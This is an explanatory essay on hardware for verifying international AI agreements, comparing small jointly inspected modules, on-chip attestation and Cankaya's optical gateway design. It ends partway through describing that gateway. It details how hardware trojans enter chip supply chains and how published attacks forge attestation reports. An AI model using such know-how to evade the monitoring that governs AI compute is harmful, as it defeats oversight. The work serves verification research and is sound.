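# Minimal trusted computing bases for trojan-resistant AI verification chips

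## Why the device that checks an AI agreement must itself be checked

AI verification means checking what another party does with artificial intelligence. It matters most between states, since a government that restrains its own AI development will want evidence that its rivals do the same. Much of the research focuses on getting that evidence from AI accelerators, the high-performance chips, such as data-centre GPUs, that train and run large models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that accelerators are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware mechanisms as one of four routes to verification, alongside human-led audits and software that leaves an audit trail.

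A verification module is a separate device that observes or checks an accelerator to support a claim about its use. Most of these modules exist only as designs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed the options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and found that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". One reason for the slow progress is that a verification module contains chips of its own, and any chip can carry a hardware trojan, which is a deliberate, hidden change to its design or manufacture that makes it misbehave.

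### Two states and one data centre

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may deploy an AI system, even internally, until it is on an approved list, and that no system may be used for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a case like this. A Chinese company runs a large data centre. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a data link without disrupting it, sits on the cables between the servers. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes what the data was without revealing it. The Americans receive only the fingerprints, and the company keeps the traffic. Later the Americans pick some fingerprints at random, and the company must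 produce the matching data for a check under conditions both sides control.

Here the Chinese side is the prover, which must show that it complies, and the American side is the verifier, which checks. Baker and colleagues took these terms from computer security, where they date from the 1980s. Under a treaty each state would be both prover and verifier, because American data centres would have taps too. The problem is milder within one country, where a regulator can often rely on an intermediary such as a cloud provider. Between rivals, there may be no one both would trust with such a detailed view of their AI programmes.

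The verifier worries about the tap because it sits in a building that the prover owns. If the prover's engineers altered it, or a factory under the prover's influence built it, it could keep issuing well-formed fingerprints of approved work while the accelerators did something else. Switching the tap off would not help the prover cheat, because the verifier would notice the missing fingerprints. As Cankaya points out, the prover has to make the hardware forge plausible output that survives later checks. The prover, in turn, worries that a tap made by the verifier might leak the model weights, code and customers' data carried by the cables it touches, or bring down the data centre in a crisis. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could have "hidden functionalities for espionage or sabotage". Cankaya makes the worst-case assumption that each government acts as one with all of its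 domestic companies.

A chip made in the verifier's own factory would settle the verifier's doubts, but the prover would have the most reason to refuse it, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Harack and colleagues describe the wider form of this problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and regard it as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they study.

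### Cheating that must stay hidden

Neither side has to make cheating impossible. A state that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits is a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. The term comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, and Cankaya states the rule of deterrence that follows from it. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

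*p* × *C* > *G*

Random sampling can raise *p*, the probability of detection, with few checks. If the verifier checks one record in a hundred and a forbidden job leaves 300 records, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

However, that figure assumes that a checked record will show the cheating. A trojan in the tap breaks this assumption by forging the records, and 300 forged records pass as easily as one. Inspectors therefore need to establish that the device can be trusted before they decide how many samples to draw.

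The same rule also applies to anyone who would plant the trojan, provided that the other side may open and inspect the device. Cankaya names two things that weaken this deterrent. First, an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica and use only attacks that have proved reliable. Second, a failed check may result from malice, a software error or a cosmic ray, so a cheat who can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear. A large *G* also weakens the deterrent, because a government that expects a decisive advantage from a secret AI programme may accept a risk that would deter it elsewhere.

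### How a chip is made, and where a trojan can enter

Work on the chip that computes the fingerprints inside the tap begins with a specification in ordinary language. It requires the chip to hash each block of traffic, sign the hash with a particular key, and send it out of a particular port. A trojan can be written openly into the specification as a diagnostic mode that no reviewer questions.

Engineers then write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's logic before it is converted into gates. A few lines added at this stage could make the chip repeat an old fingerprint whenever a certain 128-bit pattern appears in the traffic. A tester trying random patterns would have a 1 in 2^128 chance of hitting it on each try. Design teams also buy finished blocks of RTL, whose sellers could add such lines too.

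A synthesis program converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of gates and the connections between them. A doctored program can add gates that correspond to nothing in the RTL. A placement and routing program then turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Designers usually fill gaps in the layout with inactive cells, and a person with access to the file can put a working circuit there instead. Running the programs again and comparing the results could expose both changes, but Baker and colleagues caution that the programs may not give the same output twice. They also quote an Amazon Web Services figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, though a small chip needs far fewer.

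A mask shop makes the masks, plates that each carry the pattern for all or part of one layer of the chip. A change to a mask affects every chip printed from it. The foundry uses the masks to build the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer, by depositing, etching and implanting material. Its staff can alter the silicon without changing the drawn shapes. An assembly company then cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them and seals them in packages, and it could substitute a different chip or add a second one to the same package. Different people then load the firmware (the built-in software), ship the device and install it.

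An inspector with a good enough microscope can in principle find a trojan added at the foundry, because the chip will differ from its layout. Comparing the chip with the layout, or the layout with the netlist, won't reveal a trojan in the RTL, because it is carried through every stage and they all match. Hardware security researchers often assume that only the manufacturer or the assembly company is hostile. Rival states must also suspect the designer, so Baker and colleagues say they must check both that the hardware matches the claimed design and that the claimed design is free of backdoors.

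### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts that must work correctly and honestly for a security claim to hold. A part belongs to the TCB if its failure would make the claim false, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. The claim must also be specific. As *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* puts it, a trusted system "must be trusted for something". For the claim "these fingerprints cover all the traffic on this cable", the TCB includes the tap's chips and firmware, its signing key, its connection to the cable, and the seals or guards that keep people from swapping the tap. The accelerators are outside the TCB because the claim holds even if they misbehave.

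The advice to keep this set small dates from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it hired James P. Anderson's company to study how to stop a hostile user from reaching other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". The study's second volume treats a mechanism as small enough if somebody can prove it correct.

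Anderson compared these requirements with GCOS III, an operating system of the day that ran on a Honeywell machine. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for complete analysis. Most of it also ran in a mode that suspended the hardware's memory checks, so the checks were not always invoked. Testing could not show that such a system was secure. The Air Force had experience with "tiger teams", groups hired to try to break into systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson argued that even if one had failed, the only honest conclusion would have been that "the security state of the system is unknown".

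The 1972 Air Force panel also considered trojans, which it called trap doors. It saw no way to certify that nobody had inserted one into software maintained by a manufacturer. It therefore proposed gathering the security functions into one or a few modules and having fully cleared people write them in a secure environment. Two rival states can also gather the functions into a small module, but they have no engineers whom both governments would clear. They have to rely on inspection instead, so keeping the module small matters more for them than it did for the Air Force.

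In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named this principle "economy of mechanism" and stated it as "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." Their reasoning applies almost unchanged to trojans. A flaw that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Finding such flaws therefore requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which is feasible only if the design is small and simple.

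The US Department of Defense made the term "trusted computing base" (TCB) official in the 1980s with its criteria for evaluating computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The Orange Book used the term for whatever enforces a system's security policy, even if that was the entire system. It said a TCB should be "as simple as possible consistent with the functions it has to ...", but size is not part of the definition. Every system with a security claim has a TCB, but not every TCB can be examined in full. The Orange Book reserved its higher ratings for systems whose structure made such analysis feasible.

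### From thousands of transistors to hundreds of billions

When the Air Force panel met, a complete processor could be very small. Intel's 4004, on sale from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its designers drew the layout by hand. A modern smart card chip has at least a thousand times as many. A plausible one has 10 kilobytes of working memory at six transistors per bit, 400 kilobytes of flash storage at roughly one per bit, and some hundreds of thousands of transistors of logic. That comes to about four million transistors, most of them in plain rows of memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre GPU from 2025, has 208 billion.

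At one second per transistor, an inspector would finish the 4004 in under 40 minutes, the smart card in about 46 days and the Blackwell Ultra in some 6,600 years. Nobody inspects chips this way, and a GPU is less varied than its transistor count suggests because it repeats the same computing units many times. But a trojan needs to be in only one of the copies, so the repetition reduces the inspection work less than it seems to.

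These numbers favour a small device, but Anderson also requires that the mechanism always be invoked, which is harder to achieve with a small device. A small tap on a cable cannot observe work that never crosses the cable. A check inside the accelerator is much closer to the computation, but its TCB includes every part of that very large chip that could interfere with it.

Researchers have answered this in three ways. Some would put the checking in a small separate module that both sides inspect in full. Others would build it into the accelerator, an option Baker and colleagues rate highest for transparency but single out for its severe, unsolved security problems. Cankaya and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describe systems that need no chip trusted by both sides, because each side relies only on its own hardware.

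## The case for a small, separate module that both sides inspect

Supporters of a small, separate module concede that nobody can show an AI accelerator to be free of trojans. They argue that checking an accelerator's work takes far less computing than doing it, so a separate chip can run the checks. That chip can be small and made on an older process node, with larger features. Inspectors from both governments can take samples apart, photograph every layer, compare the photographs with the published design, and prove mathematically that the design meets its specification. Each government can then rely on the module without trusting the accelerator or the other side.

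### Why inspectors cannot clear an accelerator

Harack and colleagues see little hope that inspectors could vet a leading-edge chip, either during production or afterwards. Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, keep their lead partly through trade secrets. Their home governments would treat the loss of those secrets as an economic and perhaps a military danger, and are therefore unlikely to let a rival's inspectors observe production.

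Examining finished chips avoids that problem, but no known technique can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip. Inspectors can delayer a chip, photographing each layer under a scanning microscope and then stripping it off to reach the next, though Harack and colleagues are unsure whether this works on a leading-edge chip. Because no one can prove that two such chips are identical, a state that tore down dozens of accelerators and found no backdoors could still install one that has a backdoor.

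Whether random inspection is enough depends on the attacker's goal. If the attack requires altering a large share of the chips, inspecting a random sample will probably find one of them. But a single altered chip might let an outsider read the unencrypted data of its whole cluster, and sampling cannot guard against that.

Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features than leading-edge chips, and they cite photographs of the gates in Intel's Pentium, a processor from the 1990s. The photographs show that a person can read such a chip, but not that an inspector would find a trojan in it. A chip able to do a verification module's work would also have several layers of wiring. Harack and colleagues leave open the limit of reliable imaging and ask for research on it. For now, they advise designers to keep leading-edge chips outside the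 trust boundary, the line around the parts that make up the TCB, unless rivals build those chips together. They expect the chips inside the boundary to be slower as a result.

### Why the checks get their own chip

Baker and colleagues give similar advice, based on the economics of chipmaking. When one chip both runs AI workloads and checks them, tightening the checks can mean delaying or replacing the whole product, which its maker has strong commercial reasons to avoid. A verifier that distrusts the factory also cannot have only the security circuits of such a chip made elsewhere. The security experts they interviewed often favoured a block of circuitry reserved for security functions, but Nvidia's accelerators handle these functions on a processor that also does other work. Flaws in silicon are usually permanent, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at $30,000 each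 would cost $120 billion.

A separate device frees its designers from most of these constraints. They can choose suppliers for their security, accept a slower chip, and attach the result to accelerators already in service. Baker and colleagues admit that dedicated security devices have a poor record too. They claim only that the problems of suppliers, incentives and complexity are much milder for such devices than for the accelerator itself.

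### The FlexHEG design

The most developed version of the idea is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. David Dalrymple, who conceived it, wanted each AI chip to enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, with bug-free software and a casing nobody could breach, so that no authority would need to know who owned the chip. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* lists parts including a secure processor to check compliance, an interlock that the accelerator's instructions would have to pass through, sensors to detect tampering, and possibly a charge of nanothermite, which burns intensely, to destroy the chip if someone broke in.

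Dalrymple and his co-authors later gave up part of that plan. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a chip cannot observe its user's intentions. Nor could anyone justify so much trust in a casing before it had been widely used. Inspectors would therefore have to visit some devices and would need a register of who holds them. In the revised version, a FlexHEG can report on compliance without enforcing anything.

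The revised design has two main components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor is a general-purpose chip with an open-source design that sits between the accelerator and everything else, where it can read, encrypt and sign the data that passes. The enclosure surrounds both chips and erases the signing keys if someone breaks in. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that outsiders can audit the processor much more easily than a full accelerator system, because it is smaller and simpler, doesn't need to be as fast, and contains no trade secrets that would keep its design private. They find it promising to put the processor on the accelerator's main data path, where it can treat the accelerator as a black box. Auditors then have less need to understand or trust the accelerator's internals.

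Petrie and Aarne also consider placing FlexHEG's guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die, where attackers would find it hardest to alter signals, but they warn that deep integration makes outside audits difficult. The argument for a small module open to inspection therefore favours the separate form. They estimate that integration would also take 3.7 to 7.9 years, with one to four years for manufacturers to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 before older accelerators stop mattering at the frontier. Replacing an existing part would be quicker, and a strong candidate is the network interface controller, which connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the data centre.

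### How small the guarantee processor could be

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to redo the work of any one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell accelerator, so it would need roughly 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power. Encryption is cheap too. They estimate that AES-256, a standard cipher, takes about 50 operations for each byte, and that the accompanying check for altered data adds about 25. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring accelerators. Encrypting all of that takes

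900 × 10^9 × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10^13 operations a second,

or about 3% of the 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations that the H100 can perform. Encrypting its much heavier traffic with its own memory would take about 11%.

These figures support the claim that checking takes little computing power, but the checker may still be too big to inspect. If transistor count scales with computing power, 1/192 of Blackwell's 208 billion transistors is about 1.1 billion, some 270 times as many as in a smart card chip with four million. An older process node would require even more, because its transistors switch more slowly and more of them have to work in parallel to do the same work in the same time. The checker could be smaller if it redid work less often or left the heavy checks to a computer elsewhere, and a module that only records and signs samples of traffic might be much closer in size to a smart card chip.

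Shrinking the processor does not solve the problem of the enclosure, which is also part of the TCB, as a tap's seals are. Inspectors cannot prove a physical barrier sound the way they might prove a circuit. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. They judged that state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available. If the agreement needs only verification, the enclosure only has to show that it has been opened, and a prover would struggle to hide openings across a large part of a data centre.

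### Opening the module

Baker and colleagues describe how two governments could examine a device such as a network tap. All parties would use the same open-source design, kept as simple as possible, and experts from both sides would vet it or perhaps develop it together. Sharing a design also deters a state from planting an ordinary flaw, which would expose its own data centres too, but not from planting a backdoor that only it can use.

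Inspectors would need to check that the chips match the published design. They would strip sample chips layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the claimed layout. They would then trace the connections in the layout to recover the circuit, and compare that with the netlist. Chip companies already use both techniques to investigate failures and to gather evidence in disputes over copied designs. Formal verification, a mathematical proof checked by computer, would then test whether the design meets its written specification. Inspectors might also have to image the memory that holds the start-up firmware, because malicious firmware could misreport its own contents. And they would need to confirm that the security circuits are wired into the rest of the chip, since an attacker could include them as a decoy.

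Delayering is slow, but a laboratory can save time by destroying more chips. For a chip with *N* layers, it can strip *N* copies, each down to a different layer, and photograph them in parallel. The newest chips have up to 100 layers, while an older, simpler chip has fewer and so needs fewer copies.

Provers can also reduce what inspectors have to establish by physically limiting a device's communications, for example by keeping it off the internet. A hidden circuit then has no easy way to send out secrets or to receive an order to sabotage many machines at once.

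Baker and colleagues rate delayering, circuit comparison and formal verification as technically ambitious, and they list matching a scanned layout to the design code among unsolved research problems. They also expect the chips that analyse data on site to be harder to scan and disclose than the devices that collect it. This weakens the case for a module that both collects and analyses data, as the guarantee processor would.

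### From clean samples to a trusted supply

Petrie and colleagues expect trust to build up in stages. Data centres would first adopt the technology for other reasons, such as protecting AI models from theft or satisfying export controls. Once governments wanted an agreement, the makers would share design documents and source code, experts from the other side would question each decision, and inspectors would take sampled components apart to check whether they match the documents.

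Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that commercial designs would satisfy states for long, because companies build them quickly and to resist weaker attackers than a state. They see more promise in open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a published design for a security chip. But publishing a design may not remove suspicion. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that designers justify every choice to the other side, and that the states design a new module together if suspicion remains.

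If even that proves impossible, each bloc could supply its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. A backdoor in one chip would then be useless unless the other chip gave the same output. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Either bloc could also sabotage the accelerator by making its processor deliberately give a different output, which would shut the accelerator down.

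Production needs its own safeguards. Aarne and Petrie propose machines that need an international official's authorisation before they can print a different design, resident observers from each major bloc, and testing by someone other than the manufacturer. Customers would receive devices at random, so that an attacker could not buy up a doctored batch. Inspectors would then test about one finished device in a thousand and image at least some of these in detail. If all the sampled devices go under the microscope, *p* is the sampling rate and an attacker has slipped *n* altered devices into the supply, the chance of picking at least one is

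1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 63% if 1,000 devices are altered, about 10% if 100 are, and 1% if ten are. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of ten, inspectors would have to destroy about a quarter of the supply, and they would still have to recognise the trojan.

Whether those odds are good enough depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on training would take many compromised devices, while smuggling out a powerful model might take only one. Sampling therefore deters a covert adversary who needs many compromised devices, but offers little protection against theft through a single one. To prevent such theft, the states would have to rely on the other safeguards in production, or on a way to examine a chip without destroying it.

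Much of the argument still needs testing. Its supporters have not established how quickly inspection gets easier as a chip shrinks and its features get larger, or whether a trojan can be small enough to go undetected under a microscope. A proof can miss whatever its specification leaves out, and experience with dedicated security chips suggests that a small, certified device can still have serious flaws. Even a module free of trojans might observe too little of the accelerator or be too slow to check its results. Adding functions to fix these problems makes the module larger and harder to inspect.

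## The case for building verification into the AI chip

Supporters of on-chip verification point out that an inspector who relies on outside devices has to infer what the chip is computing. A network tap records only what crosses a cable, and a power meter records only how hard the chip is working, but the accelerator holds the code, model weights and data in usable form. Baker and colleagues argue that inference from outside leaves room for error and evasion, and that a check inside the chip avoids both. For example, a prover could encode forbidden model weights in output that looks harmless. A cluster can also generate its own training data, which then never arrives over a cable from outside.

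Building verification into the chip might also require less new equipment, because many accelerators already have security features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some mechanisms might need only new firmware or drivers.

### How a chip could certify its own work

Baker and colleagues outline a scheme that depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. The first code to run is fixed in the silicon. It checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and stops if the signature is wrong. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Since the operating system controls what the chip does from then on, an approved one could log every job. To sign the log, the chip also needs a private key that its owner can neither read nor overwrite.

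On many chips, the owner can turn secure boot off. Baker and colleagues suggest either a firmware update that removes this option or a hardware counter that can only go up and advances on every clock cycle without approved firmware. If an inspector found that the counter had advanced, they would know the chip had run without approved firmware.

Confidential computing is a useful addition. It keeps code and data encrypted or isolated from the machine's owner and provides attestation, a signed statement of which software the hardware has loaded. Two governments could use it to test a model. One, the prover, would supply encrypted weights, and the other, the verifier, would supply encrypted test questions. The hardware would decrypt the weights and questions only for a test program that both governments had read in advance. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with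 the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

With approved system software in place, the chips could issue workload certificates, signed records of what they computed, in four steps:

1. The prover loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
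2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the data as the job runs. Accelerators that train a model together repeatedly pool their results, for instance, so the declared weights should be involved in that exchange and should leave the cluster at the end.
3. The software checks that the job obeys the agreement, perhaps by running a safety evaluation on the model. Alternatively, it signs a log that the verifier can test later.
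4. The chip signs the certificate and adds one to a protected count, so that the prover cannot quietly delete a certificate. The verifier can also compare the computing hours on all the certificates with the hours that the prover's chips were running.

The second step is the least developed. According to Baker and colleagues, locating weights and data that a prover has deliberately disguised is an open problem. A prover could also connect compliant chips to others that log nothing, so each chip would have to check its neighbours' credentials before exchanging data. Open-source software already provides a limited version of workload certificates. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a related way to attest to the properties of large models, using Nvidia's H100 accelerator and an Intel server processor.

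### What the maker could fake

These certificates rely heavily on the company that made the chip. Nvidia publishes few details of how attestation works on the H100, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. During manufacture, a secret identity key is stored in each chip's fuses, and Nvidia signs a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip. At start-up, the chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation report. The checking software follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with an Nvidia service that they are all still valid, and compares the firmware measurements with values that Nvidia publishes.

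This suits a cloud customer who trusts Nvidia but not the cloud provider. A rival state cannot assume that Nvidia is trustworthy. If Nvidia, or a government with power over it, had copies of the identity keys, it could sign reports for work that no chip had done. It could also sign malicious firmware and publish matching reference values. *PAL*M*, like most work in this field, assumes that the hardware makers are honest.

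Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier take over the authority to approve firmware, and that both states work out the reference values together by emulating a correct start-up. These measures deal with the keys and the firmware, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the accelerator's silicon is free of trojans.

The system software is also a large part of the TCB. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in a few recent years. Baker and colleagues think states could manage with much less code. Some open-source hypervisors, programs that keep the virtual machines on a server apart, expose only tens of thousands of lines to attack. An operating system written only for verification could also leave out most drivers and the graphical interface.

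### Small blocks inside a large chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an on-chip design that also tries to keep the trusted hardware small. The design scatters thousands of independent security blocks across an accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential piece of the chip's work, such as a switch that sends data left or right. It stores a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance runs out, that piece of logic stops and the chip's results become useless.

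To raise the allowance, the block generates a random 128-bit number, and an outside authoriser signs it. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 gates, or some 36,000 transistors, and the random number generator can take as few as 70. Petrie therefore allows 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks, the total is

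10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors,

or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. A single block has about 17 times as many transistors as Intel's 4004 and a hundredth as many as a smart card chip with four million.

A thief who wants to unlock a stolen chip must defeat most of its blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and must repeat this for each chip. Reading out a block's contents does not help, because the block holds only a public key. The circuits that carry licences to the blocks do not need to be trusted, since an altered licence fails the signature check.

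However, small blocks do not make it easy to check the claim that a chip cannot run without a licence. That claim holds only if all the useful paths through the chip pass through the blocks. Petrie asks for an audit of the physical layout to confirm this, which brings the wiring of the full accelerator back into the TCB. Thousands of blocks also give little protection against a dishonest designer or foundry if they all share one design, because a hidden second key in that design would open every block. Petrie suggests mixing several block designs, and taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. But the blocks would be on a leading-edge process node, where the tiny features make chips harder to inspect. Petrie counts these features as a defence because most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to edit them.

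Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add detectors for voltage attacks and protection against leaks through power use. Leak protection matters less for Petrie's main design, which stores no secrets, but it would matter for the variants that use shared secret keys.

For a treaty, the more serious limit is that a block counts operations without identifying them. A licence shows the verifier that a chip had permission to run, but not what it ran. Petrie leaves licences for particular models and a signed log of each block's activity to future work. Signing a log would require a secret key in every block, which would give up one of the main design's advantages.

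### Accelerator security in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's confidential computing has improved quickly. Gu and colleagues could test it on only one H100 at a time. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Nvidia's newer B300 accelerators can run it across groups of up to eight. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the links between processor and accelerator and among accelerators. Eight is still far short of the thousands in a frontier training run. A B300 customer also cannot yet attest to the software that manages the links between accelerators, or to the routing tables in their switches. Both affect which chips work together, which a verifier would want to know.

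Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the H100, which they reported to Nvidia. With confidential computing on, the host machine could still read values from 1,042 control fields whose purpose Nvidia has not made public. Some details of the messages between processor and accelerator were unencrypted, and an attacker could change them to reorder, repeat or drop commands.

The most damaging attacks have targeted the server's main processor. Nvidia's system depends on that processor because it works only alongside Intel's or AMD's version of confidential computing. In the TEE.fail attack, which SecurityWeek reported in October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys. An attacker with those keys can also run AI workloads outside Nvidia's protections. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix,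 according to SC Media.

Two more attacks followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) forges Intel's attestation reports by interfering with a server's memory, using a device that has $159 worth of parts and takes only brief physical access to install. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) attacks AMD's system entirely in software. It reroutes the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, and it can also forge valid attestation reports. A separate problem is that attestation identifies the software but not the machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine.

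Cloud customers worry most about attackers reading their data, but a treaty verifier worries more about forged reports, since the prover is entitled to its own data. Chip makers usually don't promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks, but a prover owns the building and can open any server in it. Cameras and surprise inspections might catch an added device, but they would not reveal an attack run entirely in software.

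### Objections and replies

These attacks support Baker and colleagues' first objection, that hardware security features have a poor record. Researchers working alone on small budgets have defeated those of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Baker and colleagues also point to an improvement in iPhones. People routinely broke their secure boot in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. This is weaker evidence of security against a state, which would keep its methods secret.

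Poor security practice should be easier to fix than chipmakers' commercial reasons to put speed first. Hardware companies seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no bug bounty programme when Baker and colleagues wrote. Money and access could change both.

Suppliers that the verifier does not trust are a deeper problem. Baker and colleagues would address this as they would for a separate module, by having the design disclosed and a sample of chips torn down. They think disclosure might do less harm than companies fear, because much of the leading designs has reportedly been stolen already. Inspectors could save time by imaging only the security circuits, but they would then miss a trojan elsewhere in the accelerator that alters data before the security circuits record it.

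Flaws in firmware are often fixable, but the first start-up code is usually permanent, so fixing a flaw there could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues priced four million chips at $30,000 each, but the stock has since grown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Replacing them all at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, though many are different models and not all would need replacing.

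The best reply to the cost objection is that states can wait for existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. They could begin with methods that are closer to ready and build better security into later generations of accelerators. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the new chips and another four years for them to spread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

Ansari also argues that chips need only reveal tampering, because even a state could not secretly edit thousands of them one by one. This addresses the risk that a prover alters chips after delivery, but does much less about a backdoor that the designer or foundry puts into a whole production run, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states.

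## The case for letting each side trust only its own small device

Supporters of a third approach agree that trusted hardware should be small, but they want each government to build its own device instead of relying on a chip that both must trust. They would connect the devices so that each side can see whether the other's is misbehaving. Much of the case comes from one researcher, Naci Cankaya, who published the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's working paper in June 2026 and is first author of a detailed design for such a device.

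### Why give up on a shared chip

The working paper is a draft, and Cankaya invites specialists to correct it. It advises researchers to stop prioritizing general-purpose processors or accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Under Cankaya's own stricter working rule, each side should distrust any chip that processes information unless it made and assembled that chip at home, even if its inspectors have examined the chip.

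A shared chip is hard for both sides to trust, partly because a factory can plant a trojan by changing only the impurities in the silicon. Nuclear arms control researchers worked on shared electronics for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Even a clean chip would depend on the parts around it. A tap on an optical cable, for example, needs a transceiver, which converts between light and electrical signals and contains a sophisticated processor of its own. Securing the supply chain for such a processor takes years even when only one government has to trust it, but Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months.

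*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) supports part of this argument. It surveys techniques for verifying how a chip was made, builds a threat model covering design through manufacturing, evaluates existing countermeasures, and finds that no single technique provides sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites this finding as a reason to avoid jointly trusted chips.

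However, Ilhan and colleagues conclude from their survey that techniques should be combined, with the most assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also propose having neutral third parties do the verifying, and ways for companies to share production data without exposing secrets. A combination may work where each technique fails alone, so the survey better supports caution about a shared chip than abandoning the idea.

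### Confining shared trust to simple optical parts

In Cankaya's system, the only parts that both sides must inspect and trust are analog and contain no logic. The most important is the passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre so that two parties see the same signal. The simplest kind is two or more glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

Another part is the data diode, which lets light travel in only one direction. The sending end can also have no detector, and the receiving end no laser. The prover can put splitters on both sides of the diode to check for light coming back. Enclosures stop signals from going around the taps. If inspectors can check an optical part only by destroying it, Cankaya wants staff to be able to replace it while the system runs, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory without warning.

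Cankaya and colleagues also allow planar splitters, which guide light through channels on a silica-on-silicon chip. These have no logic either, but an inspector would have to examine a manufactured chip instead of a piece of fused glass, so the argument from simplicity is stronger for fused splitters.

### How the Secure Gateway Device works

Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world. It has to give the verifier a hash of everything that crosses those links, stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic, and stop the verifier's equipment from leaking the prover's secrets.

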